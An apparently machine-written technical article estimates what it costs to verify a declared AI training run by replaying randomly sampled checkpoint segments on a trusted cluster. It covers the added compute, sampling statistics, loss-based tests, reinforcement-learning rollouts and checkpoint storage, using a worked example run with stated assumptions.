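# The compute and storage cost of checking a training run by replaying sampled segments

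## Listing the costs that replay adds to a training run

Training verification means checking a developer's claims about how it made an AI model, including the data, amount of computation and settings it used. A regulator might need such a check to enforce a law, or one government might need it to hold another to a treaty. The information comes from the party under inspection, so it needs to be tested. One way to do this is sampled replay, which means picking a few short stretches at random from the developer's own training records, running them again on other machines and seeing whether the results agree. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed re-running parts of a training record to settle who owns a model or whether a hired worker did the job. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to rules on large training runs.

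Both works call the developer the prover and the inspector the verifier. Replay tests only what the prover has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for undeclared work as a separate task, and some proposals for that task require the declared work to be checked first. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for instance, examines what a verifier can learn about hidden computation from a power meter. It must assume that the declared computation really ran, because meter readings cannot establish this, and it leaves that check to re-execution and similar protocols. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all traffic in and out of a data centre, which the prover must later match to its declared workloads.

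### Steps, batches and checkpoints

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random values and changes them in steps. In each step the software takes a batch of training text, measures how badly the model predicts it, works out the gradient (how the error changes as each weight changes) and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Jia and colleagues write the simplest version as

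W(i) = W(i−1) − η × gradient,

where W(i) stands for the weights after step i and η, the learning rate, sets how far they move. Many runs use a more elaborate rule, such as the optimizer Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. Those averages are the optimizer state, and the next step depends on them as well as on the weights.

To resume a run exactly, a developer needs the weights, the optimizer state, the random seeds and the position in the data. These make up the training state, and a saved copy of it is a checkpoint. Developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely, because they would otherwise have to restart the run from the beginning after a hardware failure. The stretch between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. A run of T steps with segments of L steps each has M = T/L segments.

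Each training step depends only on the preceding training state and the step's batch. Anyone who has a segment's starting checkpoint, its batches and the training code can therefore re-run that segment without the rest of the run.

### The example run

This section uses an invented training run to illustrate the costs. The model has 2 trillion parameters, but each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only 200 billion of them, the active parameters. It trains on 50 trillion tokens in 1 million steps, so each batch contains 50 million tokens. The prover uses 20,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and rents for 2 dollars an hour. All of these inputs, including the price, are assumed, and the costs that follow are calculated from them rather than measured.

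A standard approximation for the amount of computation is 6 × active parameters × tokens. The forward pass uses two operations per token for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, uses about four more. The approximation ignores some smaller terms but is good enough when the architecture is known only in outline. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, also estimates the computation for some models from parameter count and dataset size.

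| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Speed of the cluster | 20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Duration | 6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.5 million seconds, about 87 days |
| Time per step | 7.5 million seconds ÷ 1 million steps | 7.5 seconds |
| Chip-hours | 20,000 × 7.5 million ÷ 3,600 | 41.7 million |
| Rental cost | 41.7 million × 2 dollars | 83 million dollars |

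A single step thus takes about 42 chip-hours and costs 83 dollars.

The example is roughly a frontier run, though not a record one. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some eight times as much as the example. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate an eightfold increase takes about sixteen months. The first model it estimates at over 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

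Runs smaller than the largest also produce leading models. The Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4 and reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better. Compute estimates for individual models are also imprecise. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, but labels the figure low-precision and says it was imputed from benchmark scores. The example run falls between that estimate and the one for Grok 4. A larger run would raise every dollar figure below, but the share of steps replayed would stay at 1%.

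### From commitment to comparison

The work for replay begins during the original training run. At the end of every segment, the prover saves a checkpoint and records which batches it used, in what order, along with the code and settings. It then commits to the checkpoints and batches by giving the verifier a hash of each one. A hash is a short string derived from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a second file with the same string. The prover therefore can't swap one checkpoint for another undetected, even though the verifier learns nothing about the model from the hashes.

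*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines the hashes of many checkpoints into a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes with a single hash at the top. The prover commits to all the checkpoints by handing over only the top hash, and can later show that any one checkpoint belongs to the tree without revealing the others. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues tested the system on networks of at most 500,000 parameters.

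The prover also records hashes of its data, which addresses a concern Jia and colleagues raise about provers that keep their datasets private until someone asks for them. Without the hashes, such a prover could submit a false history, wait to learn which part the verifier wants, and then try to construct data that makes that part replay correctly.

The verifier draws its sample only after the prover commits, because a prover that knew the draw in advance could train honestly on the chosen segments and cheat on the rest. Nguyen and colleagues take the random numbers from something that does not yet exist when the prover commits, such as the next block of a blockchain. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking outsourced fine-tuning, also withholds the audit's randomness until the provider has posted its commitments. In the original scheme, Jia and colleagues had the verifier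 replay the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, where they expected forgeries to show up. Unlike a random draw, a fixed rule like this lets a forger plan around it, and Shavit reports that later papers found forgeries that evade this version of the check.

The replay runs on a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides accept and that has no connection to the outside world. In Shavit's outline, the cluster's software checks the prover's files against hashes the verifier supplies, loads the starting checkpoint, runs the L steps on the recorded batches, and compares the end state with the one the prover recorded. It outputs only a pass or a fail, so the verifier never sees the weights or the data.

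The distance between the two end states is the reproduction error. Even an honest prover will usually have some error, because chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) divide this distance by how far the weights moved during the segment and accept the result if the ratio is below a threshold.

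Suppose the example run is divided into 1,000 segments of 1,000 steps. Each segment takes 41,700 chip-hours, or about two hours on the full original cluster. A verifier that samples ten segments re-runs 10,000 steps, so its replay share, the number of steps re-run divided by the number in the original run, is 1%.

The verifier could re-run all thousand segments, but that would take another 41.7 million chip-hours and 83 million dollars for a single model. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this regularly would have to spend as much on compute for audits as all AI developers combined. The formal requirement in Jia and colleagues would still allow a full re-run, because it only says that verification should take no more compute, in expectation, than training did. That much compute may be tolerable in an occasional ownership dispute, but not for a regulator that has to cover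 a whole industry.

Paying for a full re-run would not settle whether the prover told the truth, because small rounding differences grow over a million steps and the re-run would end at different weights even if the prover had been honest. Replaying segments avoids most of this divergence because each segment starts from a recorded checkpoint. But Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few data points.

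### Four costs and who pays them

Replay adds four kinds of cost to a training run.

| Cost | Who bears it | Counts in FLOP? | Counts in chip-hours? | Counts in money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute run again | Verifier, unless the rules pass the bill to the prover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storage of checkpoints and data | Prover | No | No | Yes |
| Slowdown of the original run | Prover | No | Yes | Yes |
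| Inspector hardware | Verifier, a third party, or both sides jointly | No | Only as idle time | Yes |

Shavit treats replay, storage and pauses for saving as running costs, and building trusted clusters as an upfront cost. The prover bears the storage and slowdown because they occur in its own data centre. Who pays for replay is more negotiable. Governments could make provers pay, but Shavit expects provers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and adds that very strict verification may make states less likely to comply at all. Su and colleagues have the provider put down a deposit, which it loses if caught. The deposit must be large enough to cover, among other things, the pay of the committee that does the replaying.

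Inspector hardware should have its own line in the budget because the verifier cannot just rent it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Price is part of the difficulty, but each side must also be satisfied that the other has not tampered with the machines. A rental price of 2 dollars an hour already covers the chip, so a budget that charges replay at that rate and then adds the purchase price of the same chips counts them twice. The hardware line should include only what the hourly price leaves out, such as isolation, guarding and chips that stand idle between inspections.

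### Shares of FLOP, of chip-hours and of money

The percentage cost of verification depends heavily on whether it is measured in FLOP, chip-hours or money. The 1% replay, for example, uses 1% of the training run's FLOP. If the trusted cluster is small and awkwardly configured, so that each chip does useful work at half the original speed, the same replay takes 2% of the chip-hours. If a chip-hour in a guarded facility also costs 4 dollars instead of 2, the replay takes 4% of the money.

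Slowdown adds chip-hours without adding FLOP. If logging idles the prover's cluster for an extra 1% of the run's duration, the prover loses 417,000 chip-hours, worth about $830,000. Storage can't be measured in FLOP or chip-hours. One checkpoint of the example run takes up 28 TB at 14 bytes per parameter. Storing it costs $560 a month at an assumed $20 per TB-month, slightly less than the cost of seven training steps. Money is the only unit in which all four costs can be added, but it also depends most on assumed prices. It therefore makes sense to total the budget in money and give the replay share next to it.

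Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model FLOP utilization, which counts only unique operations, from hardware FLOP utilization, which also counts repeated ones. The factor-of-6 rule gives only the number of unique operations. To convert declared operations into chip-hours, Baker and colleagues divide them by the product of the chip's theoretical operations per hour and its model FLOP utilization.

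Shavit uses a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. The example run's 4 × 10¹⁴ is 40% of that speed, and at this utilization the formula gives the 41.7 million chip-hours derived above. Shavit's own conversion assumes, for simplicity, that every chip works at full theoretical speed, which would lower the run's total to 16.7 million chip-hours. An overhead of 417,000 chip-hours is 1% of the larger total and 2.5% of the smaller.

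Published overhead figures are also ambiguous about which costs they include. Su and colleagues report that their protocol adds 14.3% to the computation of unverified training. That figure excludes a one-time calibration, and they account for storage separately. Nguyen and colleagues put verification at 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining, but most of that is a reference run that the verifier trains for a separate statistical test. Replaying the sampled segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

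## Counting the compute that is run again

The starting point is a fraction. A verifier that replays n of a run's M segments has

replay share = n/M,

which equals nL/T. The fraction assumes that a replayed step costs as much as the original step did. Small experiments bear this out. Nguyen and colleagues divided their runs into segments of 50 steps, replayed ten segments from each run on one Nvidia H100, and timed a full retraining on the same type of chip.

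| Network | Segments in the run | n/M for ten segments | Measured replay time ÷ retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 664 | 1.5% | 0.38 s ÷ 24.8 s = 1.5% |
| Convolutional network | 83 | 12.0% | 0.88 s ÷ 7.0 s = 12.6% |
| Autoencoder | 199 | 5.0% | 0.34 s ÷ 6.2 s = 5.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues give the number of segments only for the convolutional network. The other two counts follow from the dataset and batch sizes. Replay took at most a tenth longer than n/M predicts. But these networks have about 300,000 parameters and their checkpoints are about 3.5 MB each, so loading one takes almost no time. A checkpoint of the example run is eight million times larger.

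### How many segments to draw

The sample size n depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to catch and how sure it wants to be. Suppose the prover has falsified a share p of its segments. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of hitting at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, then 300 draws give 95%. Ten draws, the sample that cost 1% of the example run, give less than 10%.

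The number of segments in the run does not appear in this formula. A verifier needs about 300 draws whether the run has a thousand segments or a million, so the share of the run that it must replay depends on how finely the prover has divided it. With 1,000 segments in the example run, 300 replays cost 30% of the original compute, or 25 million dollars. With 10,000 segments of 100 steps each, they cost 3%, or 2.5 million dollars. (Shorter segments also mean more checkpoints to store.)

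The formula slightly overstates the work, because it assumes the same segment can be drawn twice. A verifier that draws without replacement needs to replay only 258 of the 1,000 segments, about 26% of the run. The table gives the draws needed for 95% confidence.

| Share of segments falsified | Draws by the formula | Without replacement, 1,000 segments | Without replacement, 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
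| 10% | 29 | 29 (2.9% of the run) | 29 (0.3%) |
| 1% | 299 | 258 (26%) | 294 (2.9%) |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 (95%) | 2,588 (26%) |

In the bottom row, 0.1% of 1,000 segments is one segment, so a verifier must replay 950 segments to have a 95% chance of including it.

In the example run, 1% of the record is 10,000 steps and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that Shavit lists for the whole training of Chinchilla, a leading language model of 2022. A prover that invents 1% of its record could therefore free enough computation to train another Chinchilla. A regulator that worries about a fixed amount of hidden computation, rather than a fixed share, has to lower p as runs grow. In a run ten times the size of the example, the same 6 × 10²³ FLOP is 0.1% of the total, and the verifier needs about 3,000 draws. If each segment still contains the same amount of computation, the larger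 run has ten times as many segments, so the replay share stays at 30% while the computation spent on replay grows tenfold.

The 95% detection probability is also a choice. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a cheater that needs to stay hidden. Such a cheater holds back if the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain, so the verifier can sample less if the penalty is heavy. The chance of detection also accumulates over runs. A hundred draws catch a 1% falsification with a probability of 63%. If the prover repeats the falsification in three runs, 100 draws from each give the same 95% chance of catching it as 300 draws from a single run. With 1,000 segments per run, the verifier would then rerun 10% of each run rather than 30%.

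Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula with a forger that stopped training early and committed its last genuine checkpoint for every step it skipped. Under the formula, at most 35% of forged runs should pass ten draws if 10% of the run is fabricated, and at most 3% if 30% is. In the tests, between 31% and 49% passed with 10% fabricated, depending on the network, and between 2% and 4% passed with 30% fabricated. The 49% came from the convolutional network, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment, so the verifier was mostly unlucky in its draws.

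The formula assumes that every false segment fails when replayed, but in the remaining run one passed. The verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped, but 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, and its reproduction error of 0.58 was within the verifier's tolerance of 0.65 for that network. If only a fraction q of false segments fail, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ, and the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1/q to compensate. At q = 50%, the verifier needs 600 draws instead of 300.

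The formula also fails if the prover can tell when the checking is over. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier announces its draws after each pass through the data, so the prover can delete the other checkpoints. Once the verifier has made the planned number of draws, the prover knows it can safely fabricate the rest of the run.

### Loading, repeats and calibration

The replay share counts each sampled segment once and ignores everything except training steps. A fuller count is

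replay cost ÷ cost of the run = (n + r + c)/M × (1 + u).

Here r is the number of extra replays the verifier needs to settle mismatches, c is the number it needs to measure normal hardware noise, and u is the start-up time of a replay divided by its running time. The first bracket raises both FLOP and chip-hours, while start-up raises only chip-hours because the chips are idle during it.

Before replaying a segment, the trusted cluster has to load and check the starting checkpoint, spread it over the chips and start the training software. Choi and colleagues count hashes, loss calculations and retraining in their cost formula but leave out loading. If start-up takes ten minutes, the cluster has to read the 28 TB checkpoint at 47 GB per second. On a cluster of the original size, those ten minutes add 8% to the 125 minutes needed to replay 1,000 steps, and 80% to the 12.5 minutes needed to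 replay 100. Dividing the run into shorter segments therefore saves less in chip-hours than in FLOP, though a smaller trusted cluster would leave fewer chips waiting during start-up.

Missing checkpoints increase the rerun compute much more. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning that lets the provider save storage by keeping checkpoints at wider intervals. The verifier then rebuilds a missing checkpoint from an earlier one by running the forward pass, backward pass and weight update of every step in between. If the prover in the example run commits to 10,000 segments but stores only every tenth checkpoint, the verifier has to run 5.5 segments on average to reach the end of a randomly drawn one. 300 draws then require rerunning about 15% of the run instead of 3%, after allowing for draws that fall between the same two stored checkpoints.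 The rebuilt checkpoint must also be identical to the one the prover committed to, or its hash won't match. AFTUNE therefore separates the layers that do not reproduce exactly and saves them at every boundary.

Repeat runs are necessary because a mismatch does not prove that the prover cheated. Cankaya notes that it may also come from a flipped bit or from evaluation software that gets an unusual case wrong. A prover that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction is less deterred from cheating. Choi and colleagues propose retraining a disputed segment several times to see whether the recorded end state lies clearly outside the spread of the new ones. If the example run is divided into 1,000 segments, each repeat costs 0.1% of the run's cost, or $83,000.

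Hardware faults would rarely cause an honest prover to trigger a repeat. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found up to one and up to thirty memory errors per billion device-hours. Three hundred replays of 1,000 steps take 12.5 million chip-hours, so even at the higher rate the verifier should expect fewer than one such error. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, so AI chips may have higher error rates. The tolerance causes more false alarms. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the replay test wrongly rejected 3% of honest runs of the convolutional network, with ten segments drawn from each. If these false alarms occurred independently across segments, a sample of 300 would contain at least one in about 60% of honest runs. A verifier that draws more segments therefore has to loosen its tolerance or set aside compute for repeats.

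To set the tolerance, the verifier must know how far apart two honest replays end up. Nguyen and colleagues trained a reference model, replayed some of its segments and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw. Training a reference model for the example run would cost another 83 million dollars. Choi and colleagues instead ran the declared data several times and used the distances between the results as a reference. A verifier could do this by replaying five segments from different parts of the run four times each. These 20 replays would take 2% of the run's compute if it were divided into 1,000 segments and 0.2% if it were divided into 10,000. If the prover used different chips, repeats on the trusted cluster alone may understate the noise, and the prover would have to run some of them.

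Deterministic training software, which gives bit-identical results when the same computation is repeated, would remove the need for calibration and for most repeats. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini model on "fully deterministic" infrastructure, with the help of its own TPU chips. GPU software often runs faster when the order of additions isn't fixed, so determinism may slow the original run.

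The table adds the items up for 300 draws. The ten minutes of start-up, the ten repeats and the 20 calibration replays are assumptions.

| | 1,000 segments | 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled segments alone | 30% | 3% |
| With 10 repeats and 20 calibration replays | 33% | 3.3% |
| With start-up time, in chip-hours | 36% | 5.9% |
| Cost at 2 dollars per chip-hour | $29.7 million | $5.0 million |

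Cankaya expects that a verification system will have to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. This limit applies to a whole system rather than one run, but replay that takes 36% on its own is well above it. With 10,000 segments, replay takes less than 10%, not counting the other costs.

### Where the figure of 1.3% comes from

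Choi and colleagues state in their 2023 paper that their methods add "as little as 1.3%" to the compute of the original run. That figure is far lower than any in the table above, but it measures something different and comes from much smaller models.

The main experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on four Nvidia A40 chips. Training ran for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. That is about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the factor-of-6 rule, so the example run uses about nine million times as much compute. Other experiments tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, the largest with a billion parameters.

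A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The low-compute part of the protocol uses this effect. If the prover trained on the declared text between two checkpoints, the loss (the size of the prediction error) on that text should drop noticeably from the first checkpoint to the second. The verifier can test this by running the model on a small sample of the text, without any training.

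The appendix to the paper lists what the verifier calculates for every segment, taking samples equal to 1% of the segment's data:

- the loss on a sample of the segment's own data, at the checkpoint before it and at the checkpoint after it
- the loss on a sample drawn from the whole training set, at the later checkpoint
- the loss on a sample of held-out data, at the later checkpoint.

The first item takes two evaluations and the others one each. The held-out loss at the earlier checkpoint costs nothing extra, because the verifier has already calculated it for the previous segment. Calculating a loss takes only a forward pass, which Choi and colleagues put at a third of the cost of a training update, in line with the factor-of-6 rule. The total is

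(2 + 1 + 1) × 0.01 × 1/3 = 1.33%.

No segment has been replayed at this point. The same appendix has a separate term for retraining, |Q|/m, where |Q| is the number of segments retrained and m is the number of checkpoints. This is the replay share in different notation. GPT-2's run had 18 segments, so replaying one takes 5.6% of the run's compute, more than four times as much as all the loss tests. The loss tests and one replay together take 6.9%, and with three replays the total is 18%.

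The verifier can skip the replays only if it does not need to catch hidden data. The loss tests work well against a prover that invents checkpoints, joins two runs together or skips part of the declared data. They do not detect a prover that trains on undeclared data as well as everything it declared, because the verifier cannot test text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code. The loss test on a 1% sample showed no difference, but replaying the segment did. They found the segment by looking for an unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints, and they concede that they would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

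The verifier can therefore run loss tests on every segment and use the results, along with the weight changes, to decide which segments to replay. Choi and colleagues' protocol does this and also replays some random segments, because if a prover added data to every segment, none would look unusual. Targeted replays can catch crude forgeries with a small n, but the 95% guarantee still needs 300 random draws because it has to hold against a prover that knows the tests.

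For the example run, 1.33% comes to 1.1 million dollars. Loading checkpoints would add to this, since the loss tests need every one. With 1,000 segments, the tests on each checkpoint occupy a cluster of the original size for 100 seconds. If the model's working weights take up 2 of the 14 bytes per parameter, and loading time shrinks in proportion, the cluster spends another 86 seconds reading them. This raises the total to about 2.5% of the original run's chip-hours. With 10,000 segments, the tests take only 10 seconds per checkpoint but loading still takes 86, so the total rises to about 13%. Dividing the run into more segments therefore reduces the chip-hours needed for replay but increases those needed for the loss tests.

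Choi and colleagues also suggest a way for the verifier to replay less when checkpoints are far apart. The verifier asks the prover to retrain a chosen segment on the prover's own cluster and save checkpoints more often, then replays only part of that segment. In the example run, the verifier could pick 300 segments of 1,000 steps and replay 100 steps from each, which would reduce its replay from 30% of the training compute to 3%. The prover would still have to retrain all 300 segments, so the two together would use 33% of the training compute.

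### Replaying reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike the cases so far, the model produces much of the training data itself during training. It receives a task and generates an attempt, called a rollout, which may include calls to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A grader scores the rollout, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For each sampled segment, a verifier must therefore check that the weight updates follow from the recorded rollouts and that the rollouts came from the model with the weights it had at the time.

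The first check is ordinary replay with the rollouts as the data. The second can take less chip time than generating the rollouts again. A model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and chips do this inefficiently. A verifier that already has the finished text can instead feed all of it through the model in one parallel pass and see what the model would have chosen at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that processing text this way often achieves three to five times the throughput of generating it.

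The effect on the count is clearest per token. We assume that the model trains once on each token it generates and that the parallel pass uses the chips as efficiently as training does.

| Work per token | FLOP per active parameter | Relative chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Generating it | 2 | 6 to 10 |
| Checking it in a parallel pass | 2 | 2 |
| Updating the weights | 6 | 6 |

The original run and its replay each use 8 FLOP, but the original takes 12 to 16 units of chip time and the replay takes only 8. Replaying 1% of the run would therefore take 1% of its FLOP but only 0.5% to 0.67% of its chip-hours. If the verifier checked a tenth of the rollouts in each sampled segment, the share of chip-hours would fall to between 0.39% and 0.52%. These figures exclude the grader and the tools, which may also need compute.

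Karvonen and colleagues tested the parallel check on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. To pick each token, the software adds random numbers generated from a seed to the model's scores for the possible tokens and takes the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can repeat the choice. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. The method identified a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens, which a large batch of rollouts would easily supply.

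The parallel pass also prevents one differing token from changing the text that follows, because the verifier always continues from the recorded token. If 2% of tokens differ, a regenerated rollout would depart from the record after about 50 tokens on average and continue as a different text. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on a commercial service for running models, claims that exact regeneration is possible on current GPUs with negligible loss of performance. If that holds for the systems that generate rollouts, a verifier could require identical text.

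Both works concern text generation by a model with fixed weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights at every update, which adds a complication that neither work tested. If generation runs ahead of training, a batch may contain rollouts from several slightly older versions of the model. The verifier recreates most of those versions during the replay, but it needs an earlier checkpoint for rollouts that began before the segment.

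Mixture-of-experts models, such as the one in the example run, are even harder to check. They use only some of their parameters for each token. Baker and colleagues point out that the choice of parameters may depend on which other inputs are in the same batch, and they recommend replaying whole batches. A parallel pass groups tokens differently from the original generation, so some tokens could be processed by different parameters. Karvonen and colleagues found more harmless noise in their one mixture-of-experts model. When the provider and verifier used different chips, they could no longer detect the smallest changes with their standard score, though combining the scores in other ways restored most of its power.

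The prover also has to keep records that ordinary training does not need.

| Record | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and rollouts | They are the data for both checks |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | They fix the choice of each token |
| Model version behind each rollout | The verifier must load the right weights |
| Tool outputs | A web page or a program may give another answer later |
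| Scores, with the grader's code or weights | They determine the direction of each update |
| Order and grouping of rollouts | Updates, and sometimes routing, depend on it |

These logs are small, since a trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up 4 TB. Karvonen and colleagues also propose storing a compressed trace of the model's internal activity, which lets the verifier detect subtle changes from fewer tokens. In their hardest case, where the two sides used different chips, near-perfect detection required 7.25 bytes per token. That would add about 7 TB, bringing the total to about 11 TB, less than half the size of one checkpoint in the example run. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a large model's inputs and outputs costs around 0.01% as much as running the model.

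The harder problem is that the prover cannot commit to data that does not exist yet. Choi and colleagues derive the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset, which stops a prover from crafting examples that push the weights where it wants. They state that this defence does not work for reinforcement learning, and Shavit raises the same difficulty. The prover can still commit to each batch of rollouts before updating the weights, so that it cannot rewrite the rollouts later. But it could plant text in a tool output before committing, and both replay checks would pass because the verifier takes tool outputs as given. Catching that requires evidence from outside the training record. Under Cankaya's proposal, devices on the data centre's network cables would supply some by recording hashes of passing traffic, including the outputs of tools on other machines.

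## Estimating storage for checkpoints and training data

A verifier can replay a segment only if the prover still has the checkpoint from the start of that segment. The cost of keeping checkpoints depends on their size, their number, the price of storage and the retention period (how long the prover must be able to produce them on request). Training data also needs storage, but text takes up little space.

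### What a checkpoint holds

Nearly all of a checkpoint consists of numbers that the training software keeps for each parameter. With the Adam optimizer, it keeps four per parameter.

| Number kept for each parameter | Bytes | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Working weight, used in the forward and backward passes | 2 | 4 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weight | 4 | 8 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 8 TB |
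| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 28 TB |

The software computes with 2-byte weights because they are fast, but they are too coarse to accumulate small updates. With the settings in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a typical update at the larger model's peak learning rate is 0.18 × 0.0002 = 0.000036. In the common 2-byte format BF16, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding would erase an update of that size to a weight of 0.02, while the 4-byte copy preserves it.

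The other parts of the training state, such as the random seeds and the position in the data, take up hardly any space. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4*, a documentation page on training that model, also lists the scheduler, which sets the learning rate, as part of this state. The checkpoint does not need to include gradients, because the software saves it between steps and the next step computes new ones.

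Checkpoint size depends on all 2 trillion parameters, not only the active ones. A 200-billion-parameter model that used every parameter for each token would need about the same training compute, but each checkpoint would take up only 2.8 TB. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need more checkpoint storage for a given amount of training compute.

Some training methods need additional state. When the training of DeepSeek-V4 became unstable, the software went back to a slightly earlier point and temporarily used older weights to choose which experts would process each token. A replay that starts during such a period needs either those older weights or a record of the choices. The larger model has 61 layers, picks six experts per token in each layer, and trains on at most 94.4 million tokens per step. At 2 bytes per choice, the record takes at most 70 GB per step, while one set of working weights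 takes 3.2 TB. The prover must also log each return to an earlier state, or the chain of checkpoints will appear broken.

### Smaller training states

The easiest way to shrink a checkpoint is to leave out the working weights, which the software can recompute by rounding the full-precision copies when it loads the checkpoint. That leaves 12 bytes per parameter, or 24 TB for the example run. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* also assumes 12 bytes per parameter, stored as three 4-byte numbers.

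The choice of optimizer can also reduce storage. DeepSeek-V4 uses the Muon optimizer for most of its weights and a variant of Adam for the rest, such as the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another mixture-of-experts model, explains that Muon keeps a single running average per parameter. This saves 4 bytes for each parameter trained with Muon instead of Adam.

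Developers also have reason to prefer smaller states because they take up less memory during training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in a memory module, most of them in large lookup tables. Adam would have made the optimizer state much larger, so DeepSeek trained the tables with a rule that keeps one average per parameter instead of Adam's two. If each average takes 4 bytes, omitting the second saves up to 784 GB per checkpoint.

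Developers can also store the averages at lower precision. *MuonQ* (2026) tests this on GPT-2 Small, a model about 16,000 times smaller than the example. Reducing Muon's average from 32 bits to 8 saved three quarters of its memory and worsened the model's error score from 36.4 to 37.5. At 4 bits, the score rose to 70 with plain rounding and to about 42 with the paper's own method. The 8-bit result is promising, but a test on such a small model is weak evidence of how lower precision would affect a frontier run.

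Using lower precision for the working weights saves much less storage. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a summary of DeepSeek's training software, describes a stage that adapts the model to 4-bit weights. During this stage, the software still applies updates to 32-bit copies of the weights.

| Optimizer and storage format | Bytes per parameter | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, everything stored | 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 | 28 TB |
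| Adam, working weights recomputed | 4 + 8 = 12 | 24 TB |
| Muon, everything stored | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 20 TB |
| Muon, working weights recomputed | 4 + 4 = 8 | 16 TB |
| Muon with an 8-bit average, working weights recomputed | 4 + 1 = 5 | 10 TB |

The Muon rows assume that every parameter uses Muon, so a real checkpoint would be slightly larger. The estimates below use 28 TB to be cautious.

These savings work only if the original run also uses the smaller state. Jia and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints in a 2-byte format instead of a 4-byte one, which halves their size. But if the original run continued from the unrounded numbers, the replay starts from a slightly different state, which adds to the reproduction error. The prover could avoid this by also continuing training from the rounded checkpoint, though this might reduce the model's quality.

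### Storage for the whole run

Each segment ends where the next begins, so a run with M segments needs M stored checkpoints, plus an initial state that the software can recreate from its random seed. Total storage is M × checkpoint size, as in Jia and colleagues. With segments of 1,000 steps, the example run produces 1,000 checkpoints totaling 28,000 TB, or 28 petabytes (PB). With segments of 150 steps, it produces 6,667 checkpoints totaling about 187 PB.

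At 20 dollars per TB-month, storing one checkpoint for a month costs 0.00067% as much as the run.

| Steps per segment | Checkpoints | Volume | Cost per month | Share of the run per month | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 28 PB | $0.56 million | 0.67% | 8% |
| 150 | 6,667 | 187 PB | $3.7 million | 4.5% | 54% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 280 PB | $5.6 million | 6.7% | 81% |

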